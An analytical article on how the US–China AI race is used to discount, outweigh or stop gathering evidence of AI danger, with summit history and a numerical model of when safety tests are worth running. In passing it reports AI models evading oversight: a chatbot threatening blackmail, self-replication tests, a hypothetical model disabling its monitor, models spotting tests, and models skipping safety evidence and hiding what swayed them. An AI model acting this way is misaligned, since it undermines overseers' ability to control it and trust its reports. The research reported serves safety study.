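# The race with China as a reason to set aside evidence of AI danger

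## AI safety evidence and the US–China contest before 2025

Race framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest between nations, chiefly the United States and China, that one side will win. Since 2025, American officials and companies have often pointed to this contest when someone warns them that advanced AI is dangerous. An official may doubt the danger, or may accept it but hold that falling behind China would be worse. Some dismiss a warning because of who gives it, and a government can also cut back the testing that would have revealed the danger. These responses raise the wider question of whether a state that treats AI as a matter of national security comes to resist evidence of danger in general or only some kinds of it. Both the evidence and the rivalry took shape before 2025, partly through the work of the same people.

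### Frontier models and the evidence about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, answering chemistry questions or operating a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers build one by passing enormous amounts of data through a network of connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because developers do not write the model's behaviour by hand, they cannot fully predict it and have to study the model to find out what it will do.

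Safety evidence consists of test results, incidents, research findings and expert testimony that bear on how dangerous an AI system is. A capability test measures how far a model gets on a worrying task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two American models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on the steps an AI system would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps were mixed. Incidents happen in ordinary use. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail and exposure, which nobody had intended.

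Research findings come from experiments that try to explain why such things happen. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions.

The weight of expert testimony depends partly on who gives it. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote two witnesses who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, said that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that highly autonomous systems could "simply make catastrophic mistakes". Amodei's company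 sells the technology he was warning about, and listeners have drawn opposite conclusions from that.

The dangers fall into three groups. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as criminal groups and state-associated attackers already do in cyber operations. In an accident, the system fails unintentionally, for instance by inventing facts or writing faulty code. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues class it as a kind of malfunction, but it requires much more than an ordinary accident does. The system would need the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability against its operators' wishes, and a setting where it could do damage, such as one with access to a power grid or cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary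 abilities but were improving. That judgement rests on work published before December 2025, so it predates the models of 2026.

The evidence is not equally good for all three. It is solid for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which leave victims and traces. For loss of control, it consists mostly of laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risk arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

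Rivalry between states also affects how a government may view evidence of misuse and of loss of control. A foreign enemy could misuse AI, so a government that fears China has an added reason to take evidence of misuse seriously. In a loss-of-control scenario, the threat may come from the country's own most advanced system, which it hopes will keep it ahead.

### The institutions that gather the evidence

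Until 2023, companies and universities held most of this knowledge. That November, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, the European Union and 26 others signed a joint declaration. They agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI" and named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of these risks. The United States and China had thus both accepted that loss of control was a proper subject for governments.

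Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes, which were to test frontier models and improve testing methods. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, wanted to develop a shared set of safety tests with its foreign partners. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the two governments and several others agreed to form a network of such institutes to exchange information about models' capabilities and risks. China, which had joined in acknowledging the danger at Bletchley, was not part of the agreement.

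The *International AI Safety Report* also originated at Bletchley, where the governments asked for a shared scientific account of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Bengio chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It recommends no policies. The second edition lists China, but not the United States, among the nominating countries.

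Members of Congress from both parties also voiced concern about extreme risks. In 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in warning that foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated actors could use frontier AI to cause widespread harm. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, said that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. In China, a national standards committee told providers to watch for models that could deceive humans or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection cannot show how common the view was, but it does show that prominent people in both countries held it publicly.

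### The race framing from 2017 to January 2025

In May 2017, AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, beat China's best player. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recounts that Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Two months later, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once.

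Researchers also worried about what a race would do to safety. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discussed a principle called "Race Avoidance", under which teams developing AI should cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety standards. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) extended the concern from competing developers to states, and distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. An actual race could push developers to skimp on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. Talk of a race also carries risks, even where the race is not yet real. The paper granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including one announced by China, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from CNAS, a Washington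 think tank that works on defence, similarly complained that the "AI arms race" story misrepresented the risks of AI and created new ones.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors operating under different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as an early case of a company using China to fend off regulation. Zuckerberg was responding to concerns about privacy, not catastrophic risk, but companies could later make nearly the same argument against safety rules.

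Successive US administrations framed AI as a contest with China. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Donald Trump's first term, called on technology companies to work with the military on AI, citing China's ambitions. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Frontier models need very large numbers of these chips, so the controls were a way to slow Chinese AI as a whole.

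The officials behind this policy had some concern about the dangers of AI. Transformer counts Jason Matheny among those who did the key work on the controls, and he had earlier researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford. (Transformer's main funder also paid for two of the research groups in its account.) The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in 2021 and 2022 from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to preventing China in particular from misusing it or being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. If this account is right, the race framing grew partly out of safety concerns that had come to focus on China.

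Coming first seemed so important because of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning of those who hold it in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research themselves. Progress then accelerates, and even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader next uses its systems to develop military technology, such as cyberweapons or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and can eventually disarm its rivals while suffering little damage itself. All this assumes that the leader stays in control of what it has built. Those who expect a loss of control agree with much of the forecast about speed and power but reject that assumption. Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that somebody can at least win a classic arms race, whereas here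 "the winner may be advanced AI itself". A forecast of very powerful AI is therefore a reason to hurry or a reason to slow down, depending on whether people can control the systems, and safety evidence bears directly on that question.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six sessions on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under a Democratic majority. She found a recurring theme that she calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, told senators to balance concerns about national security and abuse "against preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Coons's concern about values is not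 an argument against safety rules, whereas Dally weighed the American lead against the harms. Leach quotes examples but does not count how often each theme came up.

In 2024, the race with China became an argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September.

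In November 2024, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report listed two specific measures, multiyear contracting authority with funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX Rating", which moves a programme's orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Neither measure concerns testing or control. The commission advises Congress and has members from both parties, and all 12 of them voted for the report.

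The commission proposed a crash programme even though its own findings put the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and described China's progress as rapid but its success as mixed. Its case rested mainly on the rewards of coming first. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. However, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

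Two months after the commission reported, the American lead looked much smaller. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on reasoning tasks. On the same day, Trump began his second term and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to drop an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was good evidence of how close Chinese developers had come, and so of what the US might lose by burdening its own companies. It had little bearing on how dangerous frontier models were, which the government was meant to learn from the test results.

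## Discounting a warning, outweighing it, and not looking

Officials can cite the race with China in response to a safety warning in four ways. Suppose a government laboratory tests a new American model and reports that in one trial out of twenty the model switched off the software monitoring it. A science adviser, a general, a senator and a budget officer read the report.

### Four uses of a rival

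The science adviser decides that the model is probably harmless, because China would not be building similar models if they were dangerous. This is discounting, which means believing a danger is less likely or less serious than the evidence warrants. China's plans have almost no bearing on what the American model did in the laboratory. One can check for discounting by imagining the same test results without the rival. If the adviser would then think the model more dangerous, thinking about the rival was distorting the estimate. Chinese conduct can occasionally be real evidence, though. If Chinese laboratories had repeatedly run the same test on similar models and found nothing, the adviser would have reason to worry less.

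People also discount dangers for reasons that have nothing to do with a rival. Rendall and colleagues criticise the political scientist James Fearon for seeming to dismiss the threat from superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

The general believes the report but wants the model released on schedule, because a three-month delay could give China the lead. This is called outweighing, which means accepting that a danger is real but judging another goal more important. Without the race with China, the general would agree to the delay, even with the same estimate of the danger. Someone who is really weighing the danger against the lead should be able to say roughly what test result would have justified waiting.

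*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an extreme form of outweighing called the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Abiri, who rejects the view, summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later". Anyone who holds it must conclude that no result could justify waiting.

The senator dismisses the report because the laboratory's director has called for an AI treaty with China. This is discrediting the source, which means rejecting a warning because of who gives it or what they stand to gain. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the senator would still object if the same findings came from someone the senator trusts. Some suspicion is sensible, because a company that warns about AI may want rules that burden its competitors, and a listener who has only the company's word should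 allow for that. But if other laboratories can repeat the test and get the same result, the first team's motives hardly matter.

The budget officer cancels next year's tests so that the staff can help American companies stay ahead of China. This is an example of "not looking", which means ending or narrowing the work that would produce safety evidence. Officials' statements about the danger may not reveal it, so one has to check budgets, staffing and access to models. The sign is that less evidence comes in even though nobody has disputed the existing evidence. Governments also cut programmes to save money or because the programmes are bad, so one must then ask whether the work would have continued without the rival.

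Only discounting is an error of belief by definition. The general may believe what the evidence supports and care a great deal about the lead, in which case a critic has to argue about values or the consequences of losing the lead. Discrediting the source produces a false belief when the listener rejects good evidence as a result, but it can also be a fair correction for bias. Not looking is an action that leaves beliefs unchanged, so a government that was right about the danger stays right for a while, until the models change and its beliefs become outdated.

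Officials' public statements don't reliably show whether they are discounting a warning, outweighing it, or not looking. "The danger is science fiction" is much easier to defend to voters than "we accept a one in ten chance of disaster." An official who privately thinks the danger is real but worth accepting therefore has a reason to sound like someone who discounts it.

### "They will do it anyway"

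Another common reply is the futility claim, that if America stops, China will do it anyway. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, finds two thoughts behind the view that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. One is that America would fall behind and be much worse off, which is a form of outweighing. The other is the futility claim, that American rules would achieve nothing because the same harms would arise regardless. This claim concerns the effect of a precaution and implies nothing about the size of the danger. It makes sense only if there is some danger, since otherwise there would be no harm for China to cause.

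Someone who sincerely believes the futility claim should therefore still care about safety evidence. If a dangerous system is coming whatever Washington does, Americans need to know what it could do to them and how to defend themselves. They also have a reason to seek an agreement with China, and Sunstein accepts that the argument supports seeking one.

The strength of the claim depends on where the harm comes from. Sunstein observes that nobody would wait for China to pass its own Clean Air Act before limiting air pollution from American power plants, because the smoke harms people in America and American law can reduce it. AI companies can already be liable for fraud, libel or trespass, and it would be odd to suspend those laws until China applied similar ones. Greenhouse gases are a harder case because every country's emissions warm the whole planet. Sunstein argues that even then, cutting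 American emissions brings Americans some benefit whatever other countries do.

Matt Reardon, a reader who commented on Sunstein's essay, objected that the current debate is instead about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks, and that such rules would apply to the work on which competition with China depends. This is a good objection. A Chinese system that escaped human control could harm Americans too, and a careful American laboratory would not prevent that. But the claim that American caution is futile is too strong as usually stated. If both countries might build a system that escapes control, making one country's systems safer lowers the total risk, unless the other country is certain to cause the same disaster.

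The claim also treats China's behaviour as fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own choice affects its opponent's. Sunstein similarly suspects that domestic rules can encourage other countries to act. If they are right, an American decision to speed up could help cause the Chinese effort that was supposed to justify it.

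### A delay priced in numbers

A numerical example illustrates how these replies differ. Suppose an AI disaster would do 100 units of harm, and let *p* be its probability if a company releases a model on schedule. Delaying the release for further safety work would halve *p* but raise the chance of losing the lead to China by 0.1. The expected harm from a disaster is 100*p* without the delay, so the benefit of halving it is 50*p*.

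Suppose that losing the lead would also do 100 units of harm. The delay then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100, or 10, and is worthwhile when 50*p* exceeds 10, or when *p* exceeds 0.2. An official who puts the probability of disaster at 0.1 should release the model, and one who puts it at 0.3 should wait. Better evidence could settle their disagreement about the danger.

Now suppose that an official puts the harm from losing the lead at 600. The expected harm from the delay rises to 60, so the delay is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. Even proof that the model would cause a disaster if released on schedule would not justify waiting, because the delay would prevent an expected harm of 50 and cause one of 60. This official may judge the danger accurately, but no evidence about it would change the decision.

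The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let the harm cost *H*, let the precaution remove a share *r* of the risk, let it raise the chance of losing the lead by *q*, and let losing the lead cost *L*. The precaution pays when

*p* > *qL* / *rH*.

Evidence about the danger changes *p*. Discounting lowers an official's estimate of *p* below what the evidence supports. Outweighing relies on a large *L*. The futility claim is that *r* is small, meaning the precaution would remove little or none of the risk.

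A small *r* can therefore mean that no evidence could change a decision, just as a large *L* can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument of this kind that supporters of racing can use. Safety researchers may need the most capable models to study or to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research as well. If that made a delay remove only a tenth of the risk, its benefit would be 10*p*. With the lead still worth 100, *p* would have to exceed 1 for the delay to be worthwhile.

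### What a safety test is worth

The model can also be used to calculate the value of safety evidence. Suppose that officials currently put *p* at 0.1 and can order an evaluation before they decide. The results have a one in three chance of raising *p* to 0.3 and a two in three chance of lowering it to 0. These average out to 0.1, as they should, because nobody should expect new evidence to make them more worried on average.

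Suppose losing the lead counts as a loss of 100. Without the evaluation, officials release the model on schedule, because the probability of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.2. They do the same after a reassuring result. After a worrying result they delay, which reduces expected harm by 50 × 0.3 = 15 but brings a loss of 10, for a net gain of 5. The chance of a worrying result is one in three, so the evaluation is worth up to 5/3, or about 1.67, to them.

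When the harm from losing the lead is 600, *p* is 0.3 after the worrying result, below the threshold of 1.2. Officials release the model on schedule whatever the evaluation finds, so the evaluation is worth nothing to them, and they should cancel it if it costs anything.

The table gives the value of this evaluation for four different stakes. It also gives the value of a perfect test, which would show for certain whether the disaster would happen if the company released the model on schedule.

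| Cost of losing the lead | Delay pays when *p* exceeds | Value of the evaluation | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluation stops being useful well before the stake reaches 600. At 150, the worrying result only just fails to change the decision, and beyond that only stronger evidence would be worth obtaining. Once the stake reaches 500, no evidence is worth obtaining, however good it is. At that point even an official who has no wish to deny the danger has no reason to look for evidence of it.

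Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach the same result in a different setting. They modelled the value of evaluations to a company that tests an AI agent conducting job interviews. If the company cannot repair the agent, or has already decided which repairs to make, evaluating it has no value before costs and negative value after them. They conclude that the budgets for evaluation and repair must be judged together. For a government, the equivalent of repair is the power and willingness to delay or change a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly advises evaluators to specify, before building an evaluation, which decisions depend on it.

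*Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) recounts that I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had done so in 1931. The preference is strict only if the evidence might change the decision. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow emphasize that condition and think that even Good's theorem may be false. Their advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and they think looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this.

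This helps to separate two kinds of not looking. An official who puts the stake at 600 has no reason to pay for an evaluation, but also no reason to object if a university offers to run it for free. A government that blocks free tests, or hides their results, must have some other motive. Perhaps it expects that legislators or voters who care less about the lead would use the results against its policy, or perhaps the officials themselves suspect that a bad result would change their minds.

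AI models sometimes avoid inconvenient evidence too. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had frontier models make deployment decisions and let them look at safety evidence first. They mostly skipped it when it took effort to retrieve or explicitly threatened the payoff from deploying. Having to fix any problems they found had less effect on whether they looked. The way Tafveez presented the evidence could also strongly change a model's decision without the model mentioning it in its explanation. Governments are not language models, but their stated reasons for not looking at evidence may also differ from their real ones.

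### Where the model stops working

The model includes only one precaution, a delay that endangers the lead, but many precautions don't endanger it. A company could report incidents to the government, or guard its models better against theft, without giving China any advantage. Suppose that such a measure costs 0.2 in money, removes a tenth of the risk and does not affect the lead. It is worth taking when 10*p* exceeds 0.2, or *p* exceeds 0.02, whether the lead is worth 100 or 600, so outweighing gives no reason to refuse it. This does not settle whether safety rules in general slow developers down much, but Abiri argues that good ones often do not.

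Testing for danger also regains some value when inexpensive precautions are available. An official who will never accept a delay may still want to know which of several inexpensive fixes a model needs. Zhang and Esposito call this a selection value. When repairs take resources, a finding helps officials decide which ones are worth making. The conclusion that evidence is worthless therefore applies only to the decision about delay, and it doesn't justify a government in ending all testing.

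A precaution can also backfire. Sunstein gives the example of a rule meant to reduce AI cyberattacks that also stifles AI tools for defending against them. Here *r* could be negative, and evidence of danger would then count against the rule.

The figure of 600 for losing the lead becomes hard to defend when the harm also falls on the winner. A country that loses control of its most advanced system presumably loses the benefits of its lead too, so the disaster should count as at least as large a loss. With both set at 600, a delay prevents an expected loss of 300*p* and adds one of 60, so the threshold drops back to 0.2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument against racing. They list several catastrophic risks that would also reach the likely winner, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a war that a rival starts to prevent its own defeat.

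Some people may still regard defeat as worse than shared ruin. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Someone who really holds that view isn't mistaken about the danger. But someone who reaches 600 by imagining a lasting victory for China has to compare that victory with a disaster in which nobody wins, and should count the lost future in both cases or in neither.

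The possibility of a less careful rival weakens the case for delay. Suppose that if China took the lead, its system would carry a risk of 2*p*. With a delay, there is a 0.9 chance that America still leads, at a risk of *p*/2, and a 0.1 chance that China does, at a risk of 2*p*. The total risk is 0.65*p*, so the delay reduces the expected loss by 35*p* instead of 50*p*. If losing the lead counts as a loss of 100, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. This is a real argument for staying ahead, and it takes the danger seriously, but with these numbers evidence of danger can still decide whether to delay. Rendall and colleagues warn that where several developers judge for themselves what is safe, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. Each side can believe that the other is careless, and if both act on that belief, they may each become less careful.

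The harm from losing the lead is itself uncertain. Suppose it would be 600 if China used its lead to dominate the United States and zero otherwise, and that the chance of domination is one in six. The expected harm is then 100, which puts the threshold at 0.2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination. An official who treats domination as certain will use 600 and conclude that no safety evidence could matter.

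Evidence about the rival can be valuable for the same reason. If officials could learn in advance whether domination would follow, they would delay whenever it would not. With *p* at 0.1, each such delay would save 5 and lose nothing, and the chance that domination would not follow is five in six. The knowledge would therefore be worth about 4.17, slightly more than a perfect safety test. A government that claims to be racing for its survival should closely study what China is trying to do.

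Sometimes officials cannot put a single figure on the stake and can say only that it is between 100 and 600. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible existing theories of how people with imprecise beliefs or desires should choose, Good's theorem does not extend to them. Such people can decline even free evidence without being confused or acting in bad faith.

### When outweighing turns into disbelief

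In the model, an official's estimate of the danger does not depend on the value of the lead, but in practice it may. Someone who badly wants to stay ahead of China may come to believe the danger is small because that belief is convenient. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people deny a problem when they dislike its usual remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then considered a proposed policy (Duke University, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 2014). When the policy involved a carbon tax or other government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. The choice of policy made no difference to the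 Democrats' belief.

In another experiment, participants with liberal views on gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This makes it hard to attribute the results to one party's dislike of science.

A delay to AI development is an unwelcome remedy for anyone committed to keeping the lead, so these experiments suggest how outweighing a warning could turn into discounting it, though they do not prove that this happens. The experiments that Duke University describes had between 120 and 188 participants each, who were not officials with access to experts and classified reports. The Republicans might also have inferred from the proposed tax that the warning came from political opponents and trusted it less, which would be closer to discrediting the source than to wishful thinking.

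A larger experiment found no such effect for money. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) recruited 4,000 American adults. Some could take $20 from a climate donation for themselves, while a control group could only divide $20 between two climate charities. Afterwards, participants in one part of the study guessed how many scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. If people excuse selfish acts by denying the harm, those who could take the money should have guessed higher than the control group. They guessed lower, 33.3 on average against 35.6, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

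In another part, participants chose between an accurate video about climate change and one that played it down. About half picked the slanted video, whether or not they could take the money. About 41 percent of those who could take the money did, so many participants had a choice they might want to excuse.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different motives. Campbell and Kay threatened people's political commitments, whereas Stoetzer and Zimmermann offered people $20. Stoetzer and Zimmermann also paid participants for accurate guesses, which gave them a reason to be honest with themselves. An official committed to American primacy looks more like one of Campbell and Kay's Republicans, and seldom loses money over a bad estimate of AI risk. A company executive with a fortune at stake is harder to classify, since the effect of $20 is a poor guide to how billions might affect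 someone's judgment.

Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that almost all the biases psychologists have found favour hawkish decisions in a conflict, meaning decisions that are more suspicious and less cooperative than a neutral observer would think right. If a leader hears from a hawk and a dove, these biases make the hawk more persuasive than the arguments justify.

One bias that Kahneman and Renshon describe bears directly on how much to give up for the lead. In the pseudo-certainty effect, people making a choice with several stages treat a result as certain when it is certain only if they reach a later stage. They give the example of a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game starts, players must choose what they will receive if they get further, either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. Of those asked, 74 percent took the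 $30. When others saw the same odds as a single step, a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent preferred the $45. Presenting the game in two stages had made the $30 seem safer than it was.

Their political example is Israel's debate in the 1970s over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Hawks wanted to keep the Sinai because it would certainly be useful if war came. They neglected the chance that there would be no war, or that returning the territory would help to prevent one. The AI lead is similar. It may be worth 600 if China is bent on domination, but an official who forgets that condition will value it at 600 whatever China intends. This error about China makes the official overvalue the lead, but it doesn't change the official's estimate of the AI danger.

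Other biases on the list affect other parts of the model:

- **Risk seeking in losses** makes people gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people would rather take a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for sure. Leaders who see a delay as a sure loss of ground may prefer to gamble on the model being safe, even when they know the odds.
- **Positive illusions** include an exaggerated sense of control over events and undue optimism about one's own prospects. These could make officials or developers underestimate *p* for their own systems, which is discounting.
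- **Reactive devaluation** makes people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. A sensible safety measure could lose support in Washington simply because Beijing had suggested it first.

Kahneman and Renshon offer their list of biases as hypotheses to check against what leaders believed at the time. They acknowledge that the experiments they rely on did not involve conflict and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They do not claim that every suspicion is unjustified. The biases they describe would lead officials to overrate threats from an adversary, so officials might give a warning about Chinese misuse of AI more credence than it deserves and a warning about an American system less.

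A convenient error matters most when the decision is close. If the lead is worth 100, an official who lowers *p* from 0.25 to 0.15 turns a decision to wait into a decision to go ahead. The same change makes no difference to the decision if the lead is worth 600, though the official might still deny the danger to feel better about the choice or to defend it in public. The best way to find out whether dislike of a remedy is affecting someone's judgment of the danger is to see how that person responds to the same evidence when the remedy changes. If an official accepts a test result as grounds for guarding a model against Chinese spies but calls it unreliable when someone proposes a delay, that dislike has probably begun to affect the official's judgment.

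## The Paris summit speeches and the case against AI rules in 2025

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. In the speech, his first abroad in office, he explained why the new administration opposed most rules for AI. The 2,364-word transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) does not contain the word "China".

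### What Vance said about safety

Vance began by telling the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme at Bletchley. He thought that conferences on new technology tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse". His opening is hard to classify because he named no particular danger and disputed no test result. He seemed to be arguing that the opportunity outweighed the danger, but that argument requires some idea of how large the danger is, and he gave none.

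In the speech's best-known line, about halfway through, Vance said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. "Hand-wringing" suggests that the worry is exaggerated, which would be discounting, and "won" implies a contest. But Vance was talking about electricity at that point and criticising America's friends, too many of whom, in his view, were losing their industry and "chasing reliable power out of their nations".

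Vance flatly denied only one harm, the replacement of workers. He said AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who worried about workers' jobs missed the point. He offered no evidence for this and did not base it on foreign rivalry.

Vance also questioned the motives of those who ask for rules. He said the loudest demands very often came from companies that already dominated the market, and that when such a company requests safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. This is a mild form of discrediting the source, but the question is fair. It doesn't apply to Bengio and other academics, who have no market share to protect. The same question applies to dominant companies that ask for freedom from safety rules, as OpenAI and Google both did about a month after the speech.

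His complaints about Europe were mostly about laws that address harms other than AI danger. He attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, and the GDPR, its privacy law, which had led some small firms to block European users. He never mentioned the AI Act, the EU law that sets safety duties for the makers of the most capable models.

Vance treated one danger of AI, misuse by a foreign enemy, as entirely real. He spent about 230 words, a tenth of the speech, on hostile governments. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and warned that working with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His examples of subsidised exports were CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, which point to China.

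Vance closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. People might consider AI dangerous too, he said, but countries that held themselves back would damage their economies and put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

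This is the clearest point in the speech where the dangers of AI are treated as outweighed. The comparison with a sabre also leaves out some of those dangers. A sabre does nothing until someone picks it up, so the only concern is who that person is. The comparison therefore fits misuse well but doesn't account for people losing control of AI.

Near the end, Vance conceded that none of this meant "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters". He did not say which concerns remained or who would address them. Even so, his concession makes it hard to read the speech as a denial that AI is dangerous.

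Vance clearly wanted America to stay ahead, but he did not argue that it had to skip precautions because China would. His case against rules depends on lost growth, self-interested incumbents and censorship, and would survive almost intact without the passage on authoritarian regimes. That passage mainly gives other countries a reason to buy American. Sympathetic readers understood the speech in much the same way. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, found separate messages for the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party, and put the complaint about too much attention to safety in the message to Europe. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution.

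### Macron, von der Leyen and the unsigned statement

The European leaders had also come to promote AI. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and co-host, built the summit around innovation and investment, alongside sustainability and wide access to the technology, according to University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned investment in French AI, which the French organisers hoped would make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by competition between the United States and China. He also contrasted France's nuclear power with American fossil fuels, joking that France would "plug, baby, plug" rather than "drill, baby, drill", according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

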